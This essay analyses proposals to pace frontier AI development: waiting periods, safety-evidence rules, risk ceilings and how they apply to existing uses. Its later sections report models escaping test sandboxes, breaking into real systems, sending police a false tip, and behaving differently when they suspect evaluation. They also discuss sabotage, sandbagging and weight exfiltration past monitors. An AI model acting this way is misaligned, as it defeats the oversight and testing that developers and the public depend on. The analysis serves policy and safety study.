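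With a nine-month wait, the public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them to develop AI. AI Futures Project likes this because society would see what the models could do before they were used to build their successors. The wait would also delay when models could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

Shorter waits leave more room for argument about which models they cover. Amodei's version applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", but he doesn't specify which model it should be compared with. If regulators compared each model with the one just before it, a company could release a series of small updates and never trigger a wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. Anthropic's trial covers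 each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. If a rival were already ahead, an Anthropic model could be much better than its predecessor and arguably still not be covered.

The start of the clock is also open to dispute. Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as useful as the finished model. If the clock starts when training ends, an honest company has to say whether the wait covers earlier checkpoints. annawang would have the company send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, so the auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one that went through the wait. annawang would let the company keep training the model during the wait, because if training were blocked too, companies would submit fewer checkpoints for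 testing and save up better methods to use all at once later.

### How much time a wait costs

In the example at the start, the successor needed 360 days of unaided research. The old model makes research twice as fast, and the new one makes it three times as fast. Without a wait, the company uses the new model from the first day and finishes in 120 days. With a 90-day wait, it first does 90 × 2 = 180 days' worth of research with the old model. The remaining 180 days' worth takes 60 days with the new one, so the company finishes after 150 days, 30 days later than it would have without the wait.

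For any wait w, let u₀ be the speed of research with the old model and u₁ the speed with the new one. During the wait the company does w × u₀ of work instead of w × u₁. Afterwards it works at speed u₁, so making up the shortfall takes

delay = w(u₁ − u₀)/u₁ = w(1 − u₀/u₁).

| Speed with the old model | Speed with the new model | Cost of 14 days | Cost of 60 days | Cost of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
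| 2 | 2.2 | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 | 3 | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 10 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The time a company loses by waiting therefore depends on how much better the new model is at research. The company loses almost no time if the model is hardly better, and nearly the whole waiting period if it is vastly better. AI Futures Project likewise argues that the rule has more effect if AI progress is about to accelerate sharply, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object.

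The formula holds only if the wait ends before the company could have finished the successor with the old model alone, which takes 180 days in the example. A longer wait adds no further delay in that generation, because the new model never gets to help, so the delay is at most 60 days. A nine-month wait (270 days) would continue into the next generation. The company would then always be working with a model at least one generation behind its best, and the calculation would have to compare the speeds of models more than one generation apart.

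Over several generations the costs add up. If improvements come in many small steps and each has its own wait, the total approaches

w × ln(final speed / initial speed).

A tenfold rise in research speed would then cost 2.3 times the wait, or about 138 days for a 60-day wait and 32 for a 14-day wait. Tenfold is just an illustration, but more elaborate models give similar answers. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates from the same group for two milestones:

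| Rule | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The estimates also come from one family of models, built on the assumption that AI will speed up research a great deal. If ronbodkin's more sceptical assumptions are right, research speed would probably rise more slowly, and the same wait would gain less time.

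Amodei has called the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The hope in the September essay was for an extra year or two, and 60 to 90 days would fall well short of that. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days, compared with 2.6 for a 14-day wait. If the gain per day keeps falling as waits get longer, gaining a full year would require a wait of more than 174 days. Amodei does want a qualified agency to have the power to lengthen the wait substantially.

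### What the formula leaves out

A wait slows the company less than the formula implies if the company would not have used the new model fully from the first day. Staff take time to learn what a model is good for, and a careful company tests it first. A large training run also occupies the chips for weeks, however clever the researchers are. During the wait, people can prepare a list of projects for the new model to begin when the wait ends.

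The bigger omission is the value of the time for testing. Although the delay is only five days per generation, Anthropic's trial gives testers 14 days with a new model before it can affect the next one. If they find that it sabotages research in certain situations, they can keep it from working on its successor at all. annawang's proposal is designed around this benefit, so it bars all internal use except safety testing. A wait that blocks only AI research and allows ordinary office work gives testers just as long, but a dangerous model could do harm elsewhere in the company in the meantime.

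Estimates of calendar delay leave out the security work a company does during a pause, as Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run illustrates. Because research continues in the meantime, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in Lifland's model, which is probably a slight underestimate. Yet Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is unclear from the count how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

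A long wait could also hold back useful safety research. Testers can study a new model to learn how it misbehaves, but they may also want to use it to design experiments or monitor other models. Most versions of the rule exempt such work, and most objections to the rule start with this exemption.

### The exemption for safety work

Like a compute cap, a waiting period with this exemption requires a distinction between safety research and capabilities research. Under a broad exemption, much capabilities research can continue labeled as safety research, while a narrow one leaves safety researchers with weaker tools. AI Futures Project would prefer exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests allowing AI-assisted safety research only with compute whose results the company has to publish.

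The exemption also depends on the model doing the safety work properly. If the model sabotaged the experiments, safety researchers could end up trusting false results.

annawang's version is easier to defend on this point, since it permits tests on the new model but not research by it. The price is that safety researchers also have to wait. With a wait of 10 days this hardly matters. With 90 it might, if they need the new model to understand dangers that older models can't help with.

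### Enforcing it inside a company

An inspector can check whether a company has released a model by looking at what the company sells, but checking whether it has used the model to improve the next one means reading internal conversations and agent logs. An engineer might ask a new model to fix a bug in a program that loads data, and that program might feed both the customer service system and the next training run. The new model could also write training data for an older, permitted model, which then does the research.

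Banning all internal use except testing makes the inspector's job much simpler. Only a small group would have access to the model, and any use outside that group would be a violation. METR could already see the day each Anthropic model became available to most employees. An inspector could compare that date with the date training ended to calculate how long the company waited, without reading any conversations. If the rule bans only research use, inspectors need deeper access, such as that given to the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to work with.

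A voluntary wait is weaker still. Anthropic describes its 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen the period, but nothing in the announcement would stop the company from shortening it. Outsiders would learn of a breach only if an evaluator or employee disclosed it.

### The advantage to rivals

If one company waits and its competitors don't, it falls behind. Amodei wrote in the November essay that "US frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart". Suppose Anthropic led by 90 days, and each new model raised research speed from two times to three. A voluntary 90-day wait for each model would use up the lead in three generations. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last about nineteen generations, or a little over six if each model were so much better that the company lost the full 14 days. This probably helps explain why Anthropic felt able to adopt the 14-day wait alone but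 wants a law for the 90-day one. The Straits Times sees the difference between the two waits as a sign of pressure from investors. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

Häggström thinks the comparison with competitors misses the point. If six generations of Claude remained before the company lost control, waits of 14 days each would delay that by only 84 days, even if no research happened during them. With speeds of two and three, the formula reduces the delay to 28 days. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, unconditionally. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's position in June was to support a pause only if several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions.

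A domestic law would keep restrictions from putting one American company at a disadvantage to another, but American companies would still be at a disadvantage to China. Lifland accepts that problem but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei. The safest course would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. On this view, waiting periods are useful and worth practising now, but they can't be the main safeguard.

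### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped for its own benefit. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic has already taken in evaluators and begun a waiting period, so it would have less adapting to do than others if a law required both. If every leading company had to wait equally long, the leaders might also keep their places with less effort. Howard made a related complaint in June, accusing Anthropic of using its best model for frontier research while obstructing others who tried to do the same.

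Amodei's supporters can reply that the waiting period affects frontier companies, and most of all whichever has made the largest jump. A newcomer with weaker models would not have to wait and could catch up while the leaders did. Anthropic's own delays also involve some sacrifice, since it has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. These replies are stronger for the waiting period than for the rest of the plan, which includes mandatory testing and a government power to block models. A small company might find those burdensome, depending on which models they covered.

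How much the charge applies to the waiting period depends largely on details that Amodei's outline doesn't specify. If "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than the best model anywhere, only the leader has to wait. If it means greater than the company's own previous model, a struggling competitor might have to wait 90 days before using a model that the leader had surpassed a year earlier. The agency could also lengthen the wait, so a company with friends in the agency could ask for an extension just after a rival had finished training. Congress could prevent that by requiring any change to apply to every company, and only to models whose training had not yet begun.

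## Requiring evidence of safety before release or internal use

Under an evidence rule, a company must wait to release a model or use it internally until it has shown that the model is safe enough, whereas a waiting period ends on a set date whatever testers have found. Aviation regulators treat new aircraft similarly to an evidence rule. For AI, lawmakers would have to decide which companies must supply evidence, what counts as evidence, who judges it and what happens when it is poor or missing.

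### From a test result to a safety case

The most basic evidence is a test for a dangerous ability. Testers might give a model a copy of a bank's software and see whether it can find a flaw and break in. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or better instructions. Auditors examine the company instead. They might check whether staff ran the tests they reported, or whether the model's weights are as well guarded as the company claims.

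A safety case combines such results into an argument about one particular use. Imagine that a company wants its engineers to work with a new model, and has to show that the model is very unlikely to copy its own weights to an outside computer. The argument could run like this:

- The model's account cannot read the machines that hold the weights, as an audit of access rights confirmed.
- The network limits outgoing traffic so tightly that copying the weights would take weeks.
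- Automatic monitors caught 198 of the 200 copying attempts that testers staged.
- The model itself made no such attempt in 3,000 trials.

A reviewer can challenge each step separately, which is hard to do with a set of test scores. The reviewer should also check whether the steps could fail together, since a model that can get around the access rights may also be able to fool the monitors. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. In the worst case, where one skill defeats all three, they fail together once in a hundred.

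Strong safety claims need a lot of testing. If a model misbehaves in none of n trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. So 3,000 clean trials support a rate below one in a thousand. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day could misbehave a thousand times a day. Showing that it misbehaves less than once a day would take three million clean trials, and even then the result holds only if the trials resemble the real work.

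Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which a developer identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether to accept them. At present, companies mostly set their own standards for acceptable risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some revisions may have been improvements, but a standard that a company can rewrite every few weeks doesn't bind it the way a law would.

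### How much delay the evidence causes

An evidence rule slows a company only if the evidence is missing or takes time to produce. Let E be the number of days needed to gather and review the evidence, H the days of that work the company can finish before training ends, and R the days it would have spent preparing the release anyway. Then

delay = E − H − R, or zero if the result is negative.

If testing takes 40 days and the company does 15 days of it on unfinished versions of the model, 25 days of testing remain. Preparing the release would take 20 of those days anyway, so the rule delays the release by five days. If the model then fails, and the company spends 60 days fixing it and another 40 retesting it, the delay grows to 105 days.

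Requiring the same evidence before internal use causes a longer delay. Without the rule, staff might start using the model the day training ends, so R is close to zero and the delay in the example rises from 5 days to 25. This delay also affects the pace of research most, because companies use their newest models to build the next ones.

Anthropic's voluntary delay of its next pretraining run loosely applies the idea of requiring evidence of safety, but before training begins. The company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment work first. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it would extend the delay beyond the initial six weeks if needed. The length of the delay depends partly on results, though Anthropic alone decides when they are good enough.

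The reviewer's speed matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Suppose five companies each released a model every two months and a team needed four weeks to test one. Testing the 30 models released each year would take 120 team-weeks, so CAISI would need at least three teams. With only two, a backlog would build up and some models would reach the deadline untested.

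Without a deadline, the shortage of assessors would hurt the companies instead, because safe models would have to wait for assessment. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

### Who has to prove what

When safety tests are inconclusive, as they often are, the burden of proof decides whether a company can release its model. Suppose testers can't establish whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the company has to prove that the model is safe, it can't release it, but if the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, the company can.

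Proposals don't always make clear who bears the burden of proof. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted their release "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards, which sounds as if the company has to show that they do. But in the more detailed list that follows, the government may block a model if it determines, after a third party's assessment, that the risks are unacceptable. Under that wording, the government must first find the risks unacceptable, so an inconclusive test would probably favour the company.

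### Anthropic's June framework and October bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the legislative framework the company published alongside Amodei's essay. The framework would cover a developer only if it passes a compute threshold and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Covered companies would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and regular reports on their overall risk, and at least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review.

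The government could then "block or deter" a dangerous deployment. The fines meant to deter companies would be tied to their worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Their effect would depend heavily on their size. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, the EU's maximum, equals about 11 days of sales, and a company that expected to gain months on its rivals might choose to pay it. Anthropic suggests lawmakers could start with a lighter version and strengthen it as testing improves.

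In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft gave the government considerably less power to block a model than the June summary implied. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

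The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself but would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to do so. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why that would be hard. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

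The draft also has weak rules on who can produce the evidence. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. They could take payment from the company they assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

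The October draft's effect on state law drew further criticism. In the June framework, Anthropic (2026) had argued that federal law should displace state rules only in the areas it covers, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The draft would have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is today. After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

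In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. By October, Anthropic's critics were complaining that the rules were too lax. The change was probably because the government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in the meantime. Hashim reads the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration.

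### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much more. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes his plan. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or put one into internal use. They would have to disclose serious incidents, with sensitive details going only to evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

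The November plan reverses much of the October draft. Licensed testers replace self-certified ones, and the risk no longer has to be imminent. Amodei also wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can add to, and he does not want compliance with it to protect against liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, though he considers Anthropic's overall view of good practice far from adequate. However, the plan is an outline, while the October draft was a bill, and writing the standard that a judge will apply is harder than asking for a power to block models.

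Evidence before training is the newest element and the hardest to supply, because there is no model to test yet. A company can forecast the model's abilities from smaller runs, show that its security is adequate for such a model, and explain what it will do if the forecast is wrong. AI Futures Project similarly says that a company should have a plan ready in case its next training run produces a more capable model than expected.

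| | June framework | October draft bill | November plan | AI Futures ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When evidence is due | Around deployment, plus regular risk reports | Periodic evaluations | Before training and internal use, with mandatory testing | Before each coming period of operation |
| Who assesses | A qualified independent evaluator | Self-certified evaluators | Government agencies or licensed testers | Several outside assessors |
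| Who can block | The government | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The government | The government |
| Reason for blocking | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold | Unacceptable risk to the public | Estimated risk above the ceiling |

### A ceiling on total risk

The last column of the table shows the most ambitious design, proposed by AI Futures Project. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and forbid the company to exceed a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

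The group illustrates the ceiling with a scenario in which AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of a takeover on the way. With three frontier companies at equal risk, that is about 2.5% per company per month. A ceiling of 1% per company per month would lower the total risk over the same 18 months to about 42%, close to the roughly 40% that the group thinks the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China.

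A fixed monthly ceiling allows more total risk if companies slow down. If the same progress takes three years, three companies at 1% a month add up to a total risk of 66%. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to fall to just under 0.5%. Companies might manage this, since slower work is probably safer in any given month, but the regulator would have to keep adjusting the number. The group expects less risk in the early stages than later, so it would set the ceiling above the monthly average to allow for the more dangerous months.

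A 1% risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration limits each catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft to one in a billion per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that rate, and the accident here is the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The group knows this, but thinks reducing the risk even to 1% might be extremely difficult.

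Requiring evidence of safety is attractive because it lets a company earn permission to go faster by becoming safer. The company might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or spend more on monitoring. Neither would let it go faster under a compute cap. When a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, the sensible response is to stop using that model, and a risk ceiling would reward the company for doing so.

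The weak point is the risk estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.8% and 2.5%. With equal weights, the average is 1.2%, and the company has to stop. Removing the most pessimistic assessor lowers the average to 0.55%, and the company can continue. A company would therefore gain a lot by influencing the choice of assessors, and a government could do the same to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project concedes both problems. METR's existing reviews contain no numerical estimates of this kind, so the method has also had little use in practice.

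### What Washington did in 2026

The US government began to hold back models in 2026 without any of these systems in place. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

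The withdrawal shows that a government can take leading models off the market quickly, even without a law written for the purpose. It is also an example of requiring evidence of safety without setting standards for that evidence. Bot Mutiny relates that the decision came in what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives. ARI, an advocacy group that wants more federal oversight of AI, writes that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it doesn't specify. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to share information about its testing framework. A company that doesn't know what evidence is required can't shorten the delay by preparing it early.

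The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has clearer deadlines but less force, because its commitments are voluntary and an audit doesn't by itself stop a release. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before anyone has settled the standards. They may also find that a company follows its procedures without learning whether its model is safe.

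Congress could replace this with a statute. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Senate Democrats have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass, and that Congress is unlikely to have the votes to override.

### Break-ins during testing

A rule that applies only at release does not cover what a model does beforehand, and some of the most alarming behaviour in 2026 occurred during tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express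 reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents complicate any rule that requires evidence of safety, because companies produce that evidence by running tests. A stricter rule would mean more tests of dangerous abilities, often on models whose behaviour nobody understands yet. The November plan would go further than a release rule because it covers training and internal use, but it would still need to state that testing counts as use.

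A short check before testing would catch the simplest failures. Someone other than the testers could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that it contains no real passwords. This would take hours and would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake. It would not be enough for a model that can escape a locked environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July before they hacked into Hugging Face. For such models, the company would need a safety case for the test itself.

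The October bill probably would not have let the government act on any of these cases. Politico noted that no incident reported so far appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill concerns future risk, so Commerce could have cited a break-in as a warning. But it would have had to convince a judge that the next one was imminent and would be far worse.

Prompt reporting depends on noticing the incident. In October, Anthropic disclosed that during a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. It took two months to detect and report this, a delay police called "unacceptable". The October bill would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, starting only when they completed their assessment.

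### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-run test may mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

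A safety case could be much weaker if the model suspects it is being tested. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 trials, the results support a misbehaviour rate below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 96% of those trials, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 40 trials provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Those 40 trials can only support a rate below 7.5% when the model doesn't suspect a test.

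That reading is pessimistic, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without being sure, and it may behave the same whether or not it suspects one. Testers can check this by comparing its behaviour in trials where it voices suspicion with its behaviour in the rest. But the comparison works only if the model reveals its suspicions, and when it voices them in 96% of trials, there are few others to compare.

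Anthropic's results for the model are hard to interpret for the same reason. Help Net Security reported in November that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The lower rate could come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

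Tests for dangerous abilities have a related problem. A model can pretend to be worse at hacking than it is, but it can't fake a successful break-in. A high score is therefore strong evidence of danger, while a low score is weaker evidence of safety. If companies must prove safety, they have to rely on low scores. If the government must prove danger instead, it can rely on high scores, but models whose dangers the tests miss will be allowed.

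A model that has learned to expect simulations may also do harm by treating a real company's server as part of a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic found that the models in the four incidents it disclosed discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Making tests more realistic therefore doesn't solve the whole problem. Developers also need models that behave carefully when they are unsure whether a situation is real.

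### Embedded evaluators, monitoring and staged access

Putting evaluators inside the company could address both weaknesses. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees to its safety practices and risk controls. They could read records of the model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test that could change its behavior, and learn about internal use and test failures months before outsiders would. Amodei writes that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

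METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that this is practical, though the company still controlled which requests to grant and what the public could read. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the company's goodwill. Evaluators would also need to report to someone who can stop the model, because otherwise they can only warn people about the problems they find. The November plan meets this need by giving the government power to block internal use.

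Another reply is to keep collecting evidence after release and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Real customers provide far more trials than any test programme, and they don't behave like testers. The June withdrawal suggests that a company can remove a model while running it on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. Monitoring also comes too late for the worst outcomes, because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. AI Futures Project insists on forward-looking assessments for this reason.

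Staged access is a compromise in which the company first gives the model to a small group, studies what happens and then widens access. But a small group is unlikely to encounter rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, and the first group gives it 1,000 tasks a day, two weeks of use have only a 13% chance of revealing the problem. With 100,000 tasks a day, the same two weeks would produce about 14 examples, each of them a dangerous act. Staging therefore works best for failures that are fairly common or do limited harm the first time.

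Staged release also has to cover the company's own staff. GPT-5.6 reached customers in stages at the government's request, yet GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Internal release could begin with a few testers in a sealed environment, then expand to ordinary office work under monitoring, and allow research on the next model only at the end. Each step would require new evidence of safety.

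## Whether a rule on frontier research can leave existing models in use

A hospital that uses a released model to summarise patient records is not doing frontier research, and a law can easily leave it alone. Much other useful work falls somewhere between using a model and building the next one, such as adapting a model to a company's own data, making a cheaper version or fixing a security problem. Whether that work can continue depends on how the law defines what it restricts. A law that restricts what people do with a model can let nearly all existing uses continue, but one that restricts what a model is able to do may affect even the hospital, because a model that is good at reading patient records may also be good at helping with AI research.

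### Four ways to define the restricted work

Suppose a team at a frontier company trains a model to find mistakes in its own code, so that people can rely on it more. A law that defines frontier research by company covers the team because of its employer. One that defines it by model covers the team if the model is above a set level. One that defines it by purpose probably exempts the project, because the goal is reliability. One that defines it by effect covers the project, because a model that finds its own mistakes is also a better programmer.

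| Definition | What an inspector has to find out | What it leaves alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By company: only frontier developers | Who does the work | Everyone else's work | A contractor or smaller company can do the research |
| By model: only those above a set level | The model's training compute or test scores | Weaker models, whoever uses them | Ordinary users of strong models may need permission |
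| By purpose: work meant to make future models more capable | Why people did the work | Customer use and most safety research | Companies can relabel research |
| By effect: work that makes future models more capable | What the results could improve | Work that doesn't help anyone build better models | Much safety and maintenance work counts |

Defining frontier research by the company that does it burdens users least. A hospital that only uses a model would have no duties under such a rule, just as firms that only use other companies' models have no duties as frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act. But a frontier company may also work on weather forecasts or cancer screening, and a rule that covers everything it does would restrict that work too.

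A definition based on a model's ability covers more models over time. If training methods keep improving, an ordinary AI office assistant may in a few years reach a level of ability that only a few companies' models reach today. A law meant to cover five companies would then cover thousands of businesses unless someone raised the level.

Inspectors can't see a purpose directly, but courts often have to judge intent. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress, compares a ban of this kind to the law on financial fraud, which works although nobody can list every form of fraud in advance. The comparison is fair for drafting the rule, but forbidden research is harder to detect than fraud. Fraud usually has a victim who complains, while forbidden research may benefit everyone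 at the company.

Most proposals use two definitions together to decide what they restrict. Amodei's waiting period applies only to certain models used for one purpose. Larsen and Dean consider the effect of research inside AI companies. A rule that covers only work meeting both definitions is narrower, so it can spare many users whom either definition alone would affect.

### When safety research also improves capabilities

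Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities research includes safety work with "any positive capabilities effects". They care less about the exact wording than about preventing companies from making large capability gains through research outside the cap. They also describe exempt research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, so research with a tiny benefit is presumably exempt. An auditor would have to decide what counts as minimal.

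The self-checking project shows why Larsen and Dean prefer a broad definition. Suppose each unit of compute used on such projects improves the company's models half as much as ordinary capabilities research does. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company has 11% of its compute left for safety and other permitted research. If self-checking and similar projects didn't count as capabilities research, the company could use all of that compute on them and gain the equivalent of another 5.5 points of capabilities research, which is more than a quarter of the 20 points it reports.

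If the projects count in full, the company can still do them, but they compete for compute with work that improves its models twice as fast. A company under commercial pressure might drop them. Counting half of the compute would be fairer, if anyone could establish that half was the right share. AI Futures Project considers something similar for its minimum share of safety research. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety work and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum accordingly. The group thinks this could rival its main proposal, making companies publish the research. One estimate for a whole research programme also seems more realistic than separate estimates for every project.

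The same definition is more restrictive under a waiting period than under a compute cap. A project that counts toward a cap can still go ahead if it fits within the compute allowance, whereas a waiting period stops everyone from using the new model for that project until the wait ends. A broad definition therefore suits a cap better than a waiting period.

### Eight cases under the four rules

The table below applies one version of each rule. The training cap counts all the compute that has gone into a model, including later training. The research-compute cap applies only to frontier companies and uses Larsen and Dean's categories. The waiting period stops a new frontier model from helping make future frontier models more capable. The evidence rule requires frontier developers to supply evidence before they release or internally use a new or substantially changed model. All four rules allow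 models already in use to stay in use.

| Case | Training cap | Research-compute cap | Waiting period | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses an existing model | Allowed | Allowed, as customer service | Allowed | Allowed |
| An insurer fine-tunes an existing model | Allowed only if the law exempts small additions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A developer retrains a misuse filter | Allowed | Permitted research, unless the filter also selects training data | Allowed | May need a new check |
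| A developer distils a model to make it cheaper | Depends on whether the original model's compute counts | Probably counts toward the cap | Allowed with an old model, disputed with a new one | Smaller model needs evidence |
| A customer's coding agent writes training code | Allowed, but the customer's run must stay under the cap | Counts as customer service | Depends on whether the wait also binds customers | Allowed after release |
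| A drug company trains a protein model | Forbidden above the cap, unless exempt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the law also covers dangerous biological models |
| A developer gives a released model more reinforcement learning | Adds to the model's total | Counts toward the cap | Allowed, but a newer model can't help | New evidence if the change is substantial |
| Researchers use the newest model for alignment research | Allowed, unless it involves a large run | Counts if it also improves capabilities | Depends on the safety exemption | Needs evidence for internal use first |

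Only the hospital gets a simple yes from every rule. The insurer comes close, but a training cap can affect it by accident.

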